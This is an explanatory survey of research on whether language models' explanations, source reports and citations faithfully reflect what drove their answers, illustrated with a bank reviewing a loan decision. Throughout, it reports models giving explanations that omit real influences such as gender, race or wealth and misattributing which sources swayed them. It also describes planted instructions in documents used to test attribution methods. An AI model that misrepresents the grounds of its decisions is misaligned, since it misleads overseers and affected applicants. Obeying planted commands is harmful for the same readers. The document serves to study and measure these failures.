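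Their main example is a version of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that a car should generally keep its course rather than swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar principle and made the same reversal. Neither explanation mentioned gender. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain either reversal, though it is less likely to explain both.

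Most of the misleading cases did not involve protected characteristics. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation had changed, but not when race, sex or age had. This is only limited reassurance, because if changing someone's race rarely changes the decision, predictors who ignore race will usually be right. The few cases in which race did matter will then barely affect the overall results. In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, citing her executive job. It reversed the prediction when the woman was instead described as Black and divorced, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

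Some prediction errors are unavoidable because the model's decisions are partly random. If a model approves the same file in eight runs out of ten, nobody can predict a single run with more than 80% accuracy, however good the explanation. To measure this limit, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly on every changed case and calculated the gain of an ideal predictor that always names the model's most common answer. The ideal gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with an actual gain of 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. The rest comes from the explanations or from how the predictors used them.

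If a model chooses at random, a faithful explanation would include that fact. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily. The test can't count such an explanation as faithful, because it compares single answers rather than how often the model gives each one.

### Comparing stated effects with measured ones

A prediction test gives a score but doesn't directly identify which factor the explanation got wrong. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compare the two sides factor by factor. A language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes versions in which one concept is changed or missing. The tested model answers every version 50 times. The measured effect of a concept is the difference between the answers to the changed and original versions, averaged over the changed versions:

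difference = sum over the possible answers of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the share of runs that give a particular answer in the changed version, and q is the share in the original. Suppose the model refuses a loan in 90% of runs with the original application and in 50% when the salary is higher. The difference is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.51. If a different postcode only lowers refusals to 85%, the difference is about 0.01.

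A concept's implied effect is the share of explanations that present it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between measured and implied effects across the concepts. It is 1 if the implied effects rise in exact proportion to the measured ones, and −1 if they fall in exact proportion as the measured ones rise.

One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, but when the text no longer mentioned wealth, it often chose the man asking for help. Its explanations never gave wealth as a reason, though wealth had a measured effect of 0.64. They always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03. Matton and colleagues think the model learned in training to avoid such judgements when social groups are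 involved, which would make the hidden influence a safety measure rather than a prejudice.

On 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The intervals around these scores are too wide to rank the models. GPT-4o's 0.56, for example, could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 0.86. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to three other models, with 20 questions per dataset and 25 answers per version. GPT-4.1-mini's score on the social questions fell from 0.61 to 0.25 when they changed how they asked for the reasoning, but the intervals around those two scores overlap. On the medical questions, 16 of their 18 intervals included zero.

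A model can score well even when its explanations omit an important factor. On the question about the two men, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72. Its explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had the largest effect, but only 2% mentioned wealth, which had nearly as large an effect.

In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, Li, Xu and Li (2025) tested whether a model can say which features it relies on across a whole set of decisions. They gave nine models 15 tables of cases, including three on credit risk, and asked each model to rank the columns by importance. They then deleted one column at a time, reran the model and ranked the columns by how much its performance fell. The two rankings agreed poorly. On the income data, the correlation ran from −0.54 for Mistral-7B to 0.55 for Gemma-4B, and no value was statistically significant. Four of the 18 combinations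 of model and table that they present in detail showed significant agreement.

Li and colleagues conclude that models can be accurate and still misdescribe what they rely on, but their design supports this only weakly. In their sample prompt, they ask the model which features matter for predicting the outcome, not which ones it used. GPT-4.1-mini's stated ranking for diabetes closely matched how strongly each feature was associated with the diagnosis in the data, which is a good answer to the question as worded. They also measured each feature's importance by how much deleting it changed performance, not by how many decisions it changed. If deleting the postcode turned 50 right decisions wrong and 50 wrong ones right, accuracy would stay the same and the postcode would seem unimportant, even though deleting it had changed 100 decisions. Finally, on the income data, the effects of deleting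 different columns on GPT-4.1-mini's performance typically differed by only about one percentage point, so the measured ranking may be largely noise.

### The objection to changing the input

All these studies change the input and observe how the decision changes, a method that Herrewijnen and colleagues consider unsuitable for language models. They cite noise, sensitivity to trivial edits, and the use of remembered knowledge when text is missing. They also warn that a model may refuse to answer when a text is unnatural, and that text written by a language model can contain patterns that the tested model exploits.

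To separate the effect of an edit from random variation, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, measure every edit over 30 responses. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a piece of code, and in 26 of 30 responses it misstated the range of numbers that a function could return. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30, a difference too large to plausibly be random.

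Sensitivity to trivial edits is harder to rule out because any change of content also changes the wording. Karvonen and colleagues discard edits that alter several things at once and behaviours that shift with minor rephrasing for no apparent reason. Their main results hold without this filtering. Mayne and colleagues reworded their prompts for Qwen3-32B in three ways and got gains between 26.3% and 29.9%. This shows that the average gain is stable, but not that any particular reversal was caused by the changed feature. A stricter design would also measure how often decisions change when only the phrasing changes.

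The worry about missing or unnatural text applies mainly to tests that delete parts of the input, such as those of Li and colleagues and the medical part of Matton and colleagues' study. It applies much less when both inputs are complete, existing records, as in six of the seven datasets that Mayne and colleagues used. Their test also assumes less than the objection supposes, because it measures whether the explanation helps someone anticipate the model's decision on another realistic case. If the model is erratic, that is a property of the model, and it limits how useful the model's explanations can be.

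### Good predictions and missing cues

These positive results differ from those of the cue tests, in which models often failed to mention what had changed their answers. Mayne and colleagues suggest that one reason is that newer models increasingly ignore planted cues, and they think cue tests therefore no longer work on frontier models. That claim is too strong, because Dhoot and Hao found that GPT-5.5 still followed some hints without mentioning them.

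The results are compatible mainly because the two kinds of test cover different cases. Suppose that predictors judge 1,000 pairs of loan files and that explanations raise their accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. Wrong predictions fall from 300 to 210, a gain of 0.30. Now suppose that the branch manager's note determined the decision in 30 of the cases and that the explanations never mentioned it. All 30 could be among the 210 that predictors still get wrong. A cue test would include only those 30 cases, so the mention rate would be 0% even though the gain is still 0.30. Explanations can describe the usual grounds for a decision well and still leave out an unusual influence every time.

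Explanations may also be a less reliable guide when the behaviour is unusual. Karvonen and colleagues searched models' responses to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, like the coding mistake, and then asked other models to predict whether a given edit would change it. The edits that made no difference were also plausible, because an investigating model had chosen them to test. Even after the researchers trained models to explain such behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. General knowledge of how income relates to age and education helps a model explain an ordinary prediction about income, but it is little help in explaining why the names of two inputs caused a mistake. A loan officer is most likely to ask for an explanation when a decision is surprising, and these results are a reason to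 be more cautious about explanations in those cases.

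## Asking a model which source its answer depended on

If a loan officer suspects that a model refused a loan because of the branch manager's note, a true answer to whether the decision depended on the note would be enough, without a full account of the refusal. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this kind of question, then checked their answers against what the models did when the source was missing.

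### The removal test

The researchers used 1,708 short-answer questions, about half on trivia and half on common misconceptions. They gave each model every question twice, once with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer and once with a user suggesting a wrong one. They told the model to end with a line naming any information it had received that its answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge alone. They then asked each question by itself four more times.

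As before, a suggestion is influential if the model repeats the suggested answer in at most one of these four runs, and non-influential if it does so in three or four. Suggestions with exactly two repeats, at most about 6%, went unscored. A suggestion also counts as non-influential if the model doesn't give the suggested answer when the suggestion is present, even if the suggestion changed the answer by leading the model to correct the user.

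Two answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that the researchers had trained on this task, show the two possible errors. The first is an omission. Without a suggestion, the model answered in all four runs that Patrick Duffy played Bobby Ewing in *Dallas*. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it switched to that answer but reported relying on nothing. The second is a false attribution. Without a suggestion, the model answered in all four runs that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. When a user suggested 32, it gave the same answer but wrote that it would not have done so without the suggestion.

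To combine the two errors in one score, Zhou and colleagues use balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential sources that the model names + share of non-influential sources that it doesn't name)

Suppose that 40 of 200 suggestions are influential. Three invented models show why ordinary accuracy would mislead:

| Model | Named, of 40 influential | Named, of 160 non-influential | Ordinary accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
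|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never names the suggestion | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Always names it | 40 | 160 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Names it now and then | 10 | 8 | 81% | 0.60 |

A model that never names a source is right in 80% of cases because most suggestions don't affect its answer. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.50, the same as guessing.

### Results for eleven models

| Model | Named when influential | Named when non-influential | Influential cases | Balanced accuracy |
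|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 270 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 396 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 266 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 298 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 237 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 207 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 191 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 126 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 282 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 225 | 0.53 |
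| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 184 | 0.50 |

Nine of the models named an influential suggestion in 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 named influential suggestions much more often, but they also named suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini named those almost as often as the influential ones.

A single report is of little use to a reader, even from GPT-5.5, which had the best score in the table. About 8% of the suggestions influenced the model. Based on the published counts, a suggestion it named had roughly a 17% chance of having influenced it, so most of its mentions were false attributions. A suggestion it didn't name had about a 5% chance, which is not much lower than the 8% for all suggestions.

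The researchers also had a language model read the rest of the response, beyond the closing line, in a sample of cases. It found that the frontier models had disclosed the influence there in at most 3% of influential cases, so looking only at the closing line does not explain the low scores. Some responses mentioned the suggestion ("Norway (which you mentioned)") without saying that the answer depended on it.

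The choice of questions raises a more serious doubt. Frontier models rarely followed suggestions on trivia, so most of the influential suggestions were on questions about misconceptions. Some of these questions have a right answer with unusual wording, such as "No comment", which a model may give only if someone suggests it. The suggestion may then have changed the phrasing more than the substance. This explanation is less likely when the suggestion is wrong. Yet the nine models that seldom named suggestions still named only 30% of those that led them to a wrong answer, compared with 13% of influential right ones.

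A model might also interpret "depends on" more loosely than the researchers did and name anything it had considered. Zhou and colleagues tried explicitly telling models to name only information without which the answer would have been different. On three small open-weight models, this changed how often they named suggestions more than it changed how accurately they did so. Qwen3-14B, for example, named 78% of influential suggestions and 44% of non-influential ones, and its balanced accuracy was slightly lower than with the original wording. A clearer instruction could still help the frontier models, which are better at following instructions.

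Reports also depended on where the information appeared. For eight of the models, the researchers put the answer in the system prompt, which holds a business's standing instructions to the model. When they labelled it as an answer key for grading, Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in 92% of the 40 cases where it influenced the model's answer, and never when it didn't. It had named only 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never named the key when it influenced their answers, though they had only 8 and 14 such cases. When the system prompt simply gave the answer as context, six of the eight models often named it even if it had made no difference. If a model reports one kind of source well, a bank therefore can't assume it will do the same for others, such as lending rules, an applicant's letter or a manager's note.

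Rerunning the model works much better than asking it. Zhou and colleagues report that a single extra run without the suggestion reproduces the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is somewhat inflated because the extra run is one of the four that determined the label, but the frontier models' own reports on user suggestions scored at most 0.66. Zhou and colleagues recommend that in high-stakes settings source reports complement such reruns, not replace them.

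Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, applied a similar test to single words. They deleted one word at a time from a chain of thought. When a deletion changed the model's most likely next word, they asked the same model whether deleting that word would change it. Four open-weight models wrongly answered no in 10.7% to 79.7% of these cases, depending on the model and the questions. Many of these changes were trivial. For example, deleting "and" changed the next word from "complete" to "significant".

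Jiang and colleagues also report that models denied the influence of 9.1% to 68.0% of the prompt words that substantially affected a whole response. This is weaker evidence of misreporting, because they measured whether deleting a word changed the probability of the response but asked the model whether deleting it would change the response's claims or numbers. A model can truthfully say no even when the probability has changed.

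### Agreement and dependence

If the manager's note recommends refusal and the model refuses, this doesn't show that the model followed the note, because it might have refused anyway. In one of Zhou and colleagues' question sets, Qwen3-8B gave 427 right answers to questions for which the user had suggested the right answer, excluding questions on which its unaided answers were mixed. In 334 of these cases, the model was usually right without the suggestion, and in the other 93 it was usually wrong. The answers alone don't show which cases belong to which group.

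The researchers also scored a rule that needs no model and names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. On the answers of the open-weight models they had trained, this rule scored 0.76 to 0.89, because a model rarely repeats a wrong suggestion unless the suggestion swayed it. When the suggestion was right, the rule scored only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models. Among only the answers that agree with the suggestion, it scores exactly 0.50, because it names the suggestion every time. The frontier models' own reports scored 0.50 to 0.66 on answers that agreed with the suggestion.

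This matters when people treat the model as a second opinion. A credit committee that sees a manager and a model both recommend refusing a loan may think it has two judgements. If the model would have approved the loan without the manager's note, the committee is counting the manager's judgement twice.

### Citations that support a claim and citations that produced it

With a citation, a model reports its source for a single statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. A citation that meets the first two conditions is correct, and most evaluations check only those two conditions.

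Many citations fail because the page does not support the statement. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, had a language model compare 761,495 citations from ten search-assisted models with the cited web pages. It judged that 30.6% of the citations distorted the page, with rates from 12.3% for the best model to 44.9% for the worst. Checking whether a page supports a statement is therefore well worth doing, but it does not test the third condition.

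Wallat and colleagues tested that condition on Command R+, which Cohere had trained to cite documents. They pasted short phrases from the model's answers into documents it had not cited for those statements. The same test later led a model to cite the Batman cartoon. Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for another statement.

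These figures don't show how many of the citations the pasted phrase caused. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control condition. They ran the model on the same documents without the pasted words and subtracted:

effect of the pasted words = citation rate with them − citation rate without them

The results for their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, on one set of Wikipedia-based questions show why the subtraction matters:

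| Where the words go | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| A passage from an unrelated question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| A passage already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |

In the first row, the control is zero by design. The researchers turned off random sampling, so the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and removing the pasted words restores the original prompt. They had also chosen a passage that the original answer didn't cite. In the second row, they had to measure the control. Across all their models and datasets, the models cited an unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

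The last row counts a citation anywhere in the answer. The control shows that the model was citing all these passages anyway, so an 84% citation rate is not in itself alarming. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, pasted words raised the citation rate for such passages by 11 to 20 points across the four datasets.

Their estimate that one citation in seven is unfaithful fits two of their three Wikipedia-based datasets, but the rate on the third was one in eleven. These rates are far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for relevant but uncited documents. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Wallat and colleagues scored only answers in which the original phrase reappeared, so the lower rates don't show that models have improved.

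Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that cited the altered passage may have been following their instruction to answer only from the passages, since the altered passage now contained the words of the claim. They had not checked by hand how often this was the case. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) offer some independent support for the mechanism Khan and Bhuyan suspect. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, they found that one model of similar size relies heavily on matching names between question and document when it decides whether to cite.

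Khan and Bhuyan tested three search models that had been trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. Two of them showed no reliable change in how often their citations followed the pasted words. The third model's citations followed those words slightly more often on all four datasets, but only the 3-point rise on web text was statistically significant. This makes sense because a model that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward. However, the study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, and it gave each model five fixed passages, although these models had learned to search for their own.

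### Whether the passage or the model's memory supplied the fact

Moving a citation by pasting in words shows that the citation is fragile, but not where the answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where answers came from by changing a fact in the retrieved passages. For example, if the answer and the passages both contained the year 1984, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false year and asked again. A model that gave the false year had used the passages, while one that still gave 1984 had answered from knowledge stored in its parameters.

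Across six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. Among the five sizes of Qwen2.5, this share generally rose with model size. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, compared with 93% to 98% of the claims from the passages, so checking for a citation was almost no help in telling where a claim came from.

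How often a model answers from memory depends heavily on the edit to the passage. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage carefully, so the test partly measures how readily a model accepts altered text. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false value and the true one, noting that the source seemed to be wrong.

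Abbas and colleagues also tried programs that check whether a passage supports a claim. These did no better than chance at identifying whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is right for ordinary documents, where the page and the model's memory agree, so no check of support could show which one the answer came from. But it doesn't explain their result, because they had removed the true value from every passage. A claim from memory therefore contradicted the passage it cited, and a good checker should have detected that. The experiment mainly shows that these checkers fail to detect a changed date.

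Replacing a fact can also lead to a different conclusion from removing it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but when the passages gave a false value, it followed them in 191 of these cases. Replacement therefore shows that the passages influenced those 191 answers, while a removal test would probably find no influence, since the model gives the same answer without the passages.

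Both verdicts are useful for different purposes. Suppose the bank's policy caps loans at 4.5 times income, and the model learned the same figure in training. Deleting the policy page wouldn't change the decision. If the bank then lowers the cap to 4, the loan officer needs to know whether the model will follow the new page or cite it while still using the old figure, which only a test that changes the figure can show.

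### From one suggestion to a loan file

These citation tests all start from the passages a model cited or the claims it made, so they can miss an uncited passage that changed the answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a method that would find such passages, by sorting them both by whether the model cited them and by whether removing them changes the output. The evidence so far is one worked example from a small model, in which seven uncited passages affected the output and one of the cited passages hardly did. This example may overstate the problem, because the paper sets the threshold for influence so that about half of the passages in any example pass it.

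The removal test suits a user's suggestion because the suggestion points to one answer and the question makes sense without it. A payslip doesn't point to approval or refusal. If the officer removes it, the model may refuse because the file no longer contains proof of income, which would be little evidence of whether the salary on the payslip had mattered. Replacing the payslip with one that shows a higher salary would be a better test, but the officer would have to make the same change everywhere else the salary appears.

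The test also counts information that only reinforces an answer as having no influence, which can make an honest report look false. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the model didn't recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" in the question, and its reasoning deferred to a search result, which it then named as its source. The test scored this as a false attribution because the model had reached the same answer in three of the four runs without the search result. The report may still have been true of that run, even though the model didn't usually need the search result.

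The main obstacle to testing a whole file is the number of runs. Zhou and colleagues needed four extra runs to test one suggestion and eight to test two sources that disagreed. At four runs per page, a 300-page loan file would take 1,200 runs. Each run would process about 120,000 tokens, so checking one decision would use about 144 million. Testing pages one at a time would still miss those that matter only in combination, and testing all 44,850 pairs of pages would take 179,400 runs.

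## Finding which passages mattered in a large prompt

Most of a loan file has little to do with the decision. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) tested models on questions about texts with a median length of 103,000 tokens, not much shorter than the 300-page file. The evidence needed for an answer made up a median of 0.66% of the text, which in the loan file would be about two pages. All of that evidence was in one place in only 11% of cases. The model has to find and combine those pages to decide well, then identify them again to report its sources truthfully. Anyone checking the report has to choose pages to test without knowing which ones matter.

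### Cost and redundancy

Suppose the loan officer divides the file into 200 passages. The simplest test is leave-one-out, which removes each passage in turn and reruns the model. According to *Jevidence* (2026), it takes one run per passage plus one on the full input, so 201 runs here. Researchers usually measure how far each removal lowers the probability the model assigns to its original answer, so they don't have to repeat each run.

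Leave-one-out misses repeated information because it removes only one passage at a time. If the payslip and the tax return both state the applicant's low income, and the model refuses whenever that income appears in the file and approves otherwise, both documents score zero. To be sure of catching every such combination, the officer would have to test every selection of passages. Each passage can be in or out, so 200 passages give 2^200 versions of the file, or about 1.6 × 10^60.

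Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a joint result among the contributors. Imagine adding the passages to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and recording how much each one raises the probability of refusal when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

Shapley value of i = sum over every set S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

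Here n is the number of passages, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the probability of refusal when the model sees only the passages in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the passages in S come before passage i.

With only the payslip and the tax return, there are two possible orders. Whichever document comes first raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each document comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is one half.

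The same score can also mean that the model needs both passages. Suppose it refuses only when it sees both a low salary on the payslip and a large debt on the bank statement. Whichever comes second triggers the refusal, so each again averages one half.

| | Leave-one-out | Each passage alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Both passages are needed | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

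Shapley values find the repeated income that leave-one-out misses, but they don't show whether removing one document would have changed the decision, so an officer who wants to know both needs both scores.

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires running the model on every possible selection of passages, so researchers estimate it by adding passages one at a time in a few random orders. With 200 passages, 20 orders take 4,000 runs. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids these runs by having a language model break the answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. This takes much less computation, but it measures how well a source supports the answer rather than how much it influenced the answer.

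### Estimating influence with fewer runs

*ContextCite* estimates influence from a small number of random removals. It works as follows:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences, about half of them, and calculate the probability p that the model would still give its original answer. Repeat this with other random selections.
2. Convert each probability to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which can take any value and is easier to predict than a number confined between 0 and 1.
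3. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted value by adding up a weight for each sentence present. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero.
4. Treat the remaining weights as the sentences' scores.

In one example, the method needed only 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, because an answer usually depends on just a few sentences. The weights also predict the effects of new removals well. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared the predicted and actual rankings of these effects for three models on three main datasets and found correlations from 0.77 to 0.97.

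Random removal handles some redundancy, because about half of the runs that lack the tax return also lack the payslip. In the all-or-nothing example, each document would get a weight of about one half. But the weight shrinks quickly as more documents repeat the same fact. If three documents state the income, each matters only in the quarter of runs that lack the other two. If twelve payslips state it, each matters in only one run in 2,048, and the method would probably give all of them a weight of zero. Shapley values would give each payslip a weight of one twelfth.

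*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for a fixed number of passages, five by default. With 200 passages, it starts by scoring eight groups of 25. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and scores the new groups. After six rounds, five single passages remain. The method runs this search three times, each with a different way of scoring groups: leave-one-out, the effect of the group alone, and a version of the Shapley value that averages only the largest 20% of contributions. Each passage gets its highest score from the three searches, and the method returns the top five. With 20 random orders, the Shapley search takes about 1,200 runs instead of 4,000, and the later runs are short because they leave out the discarded text.

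To test accuracy, Wang and colleagues planted, at five random places in a long document, an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. They divided the document into 100-word passages and used each method to pick the five most responsible for the wrong answer. The results below are for documents averaging about 11,000 words and answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Precision is the share of picked passages that contained a planted instruction.

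| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Llama to cite passages | 0.22 | 2 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |
| *ContextCite*, 500 runs | 0.72 | 411 |
| *TracLLM* | 0.94 | 404 |

Leave-one-out did worst because removing one copy left four others that still produced the wrong answer. Testing each passage alone did as well as *TracLLM* in a hundredth of the time, but only because each copy was enough to produce the wrong answer by itself. When Wang and colleagues planted two texts that worked only in combination, testing passages alone found 14% of them and *TracLLM* found 95%. The passages that *TracLLM* identified also affected the answer as it had indicated. In a version with three planted copies, removing the five passages it identified cut the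 attack's success rate from 77% to 3%.

Most facts in a loan file influence the model less than a planted command does. The search always returns five passages, whether one mattered or twenty did. It could miss passages that have opposite effects, because a group containing both a low salary and a letter promising a large raise may score close to zero. These methods work best with the model's output probabilities, which commercial developers often withhold. *TracLLM* can compare the wording of answers instead.

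The officer could apply the same idea by hand. The file has five kinds of document: payslips, tax returns, bank statements, a valuation and letters. Including or leaving out each kind gives 32 versions of the file, and running each version four times would take 128 runs. Since the versions average half the length of the file, this would use about 7.7 million tokens, compared with 144 million for removing every page in turn. The officer would learn whether any kind of document mattered, alone or in combination, and could then divide up the ones that did. The difficulty with missing payslips remains, since the model may refuse when a required document is absent.

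Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show that every leave-one-out score can be estimated without using more runs as the prompt grows. Their method slightly reduces the presence of random combinations of tokens, measures how the output changes, and extrapolates to full removal. If the output changes smoothly enough, the number of runs depends only on the acceptable error, and halving that error roughly doubles the runs. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. So far they have tested the method on a model with about a billion parameters and a small retrieval task. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, and because it estimates leave-one-out scores, it would still give both copies of the income a score of zero.

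Measuring influence while the model answers would avoid reruns. Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, label each document with a marker and fine-tune the model. For each word the model writes, they record the score it gives to writing each marker instead. They treat these scores as evidence that a document influenced the answer, based on an earlier finding that such scores track how relevant a document is to a question, but a relevant document may have had no influence.

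### Asking the model to cite its passages

Asking Llama to cite the responsible passages took about two seconds, but on the three sets of long documents only 21% to 25% of the passages it named contained the planted instruction. The figure was 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and 94% to 98% for *TracLLM*. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues planted false statements among 50 short retrieved texts. GPT-4o did about as well as *TracLLM* on two of the three datasets and better on the third, with a precision of 0.88 against 0.80. When the researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to each false text, GPT-4o's precision fell to between 0.37 and 0.55.

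This comparison is weaker evidence against source reports than it appears. The prompt asked for texts that supported the answer, and a command to give a wrong answer doesn't support that answer in the ordinary sense. GPT-4o was also explaining answers that Llama had given, so its results don't show whether a model can report what influenced its own answers. They show that a capable reader can often guess which passage produced an answer, and that anyone who can write to the file can interfere with the guess by adding such a command, as an applicant could in a letter.

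### Passages the model already knew

All these removal methods give a low score to a passage whose content the model knows from training. Trinh and colleagues trained models on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared how four methods, including *ContextCite* and *TracLLM*, ranked the same passages before and after. Agreement was 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores from three of the methods also shifted downwards after training.

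The lower score, which Trinh and colleagues call unfaithful, is correct as a measure of influence because the model no longer needs the passage. The problem is that a page of lending policy could score zero either because it was irrelevant or because the model had already learned the policy.

The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model knew from training and which were new to it. The best result was 52%, where guessing would give 50%. Their labels show which documents the model had trained on, not whether it answered from memory or from the copy in the prompt. Some apparent errors may therefore be cases where the model used the copy in the prompt even though it already knew the passage.

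### How well models use long prompts

An auditor can measure the influence of a passage only if the model used it. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models of the time used information less well when it was in the middle of a long input than when it was near either end. Advertised context windows have since grown to a million tokens, but performance still falls well before the window is full.

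*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on prompts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Huang and colleagues averaged each model's scores over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and again over lengths up to a million. The overall score was 24% lower on average in the second case, with drops ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Scores for finding particular facts fell most. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 88 to 47, while both scored about 98 at learning a task from many examples. Some of these losses may come from the test itself, because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any prompt that exceeded a model's context window.

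The loan file is about 120,000 tokens long, a length at which leading models do fairly well, at least on simple questions. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), closed frontier models did quite well on several basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but every model did much worse as the tasks became harder. *Beyond Context Length*, whose tests included the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, found that questions also became harder as the evidence took up more text and was more spread out. Checking one salary is therefore much easier for a model than reconciling twelve payslips with a tax return 100 pages later.

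Long inputs can also cause errors even when the model finds everything it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the scores of 26 models fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when inputs went from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most also invented answers more often when asked about things that were not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air, for example, did so 3.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000.

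### Source reports in long prompts

No known experiment varies the length of the prompt and checks the model's account of which passages it used against how its answer changes when passages are removed. The closest experiments check whether models cite the passages that support an answer.

*Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) had older models find the evidence for claims in scientific papers. When Llama read a paper in a single pass, it found about 60% of the evidence in short papers and 40% in papers of 20,000 tokens or more. When the researchers asked about one claim at a time, length made almost no difference. An officer may get better page references by asking about each reason for a refusal separately, but a page that supports a reason did not necessarily influence the decision.

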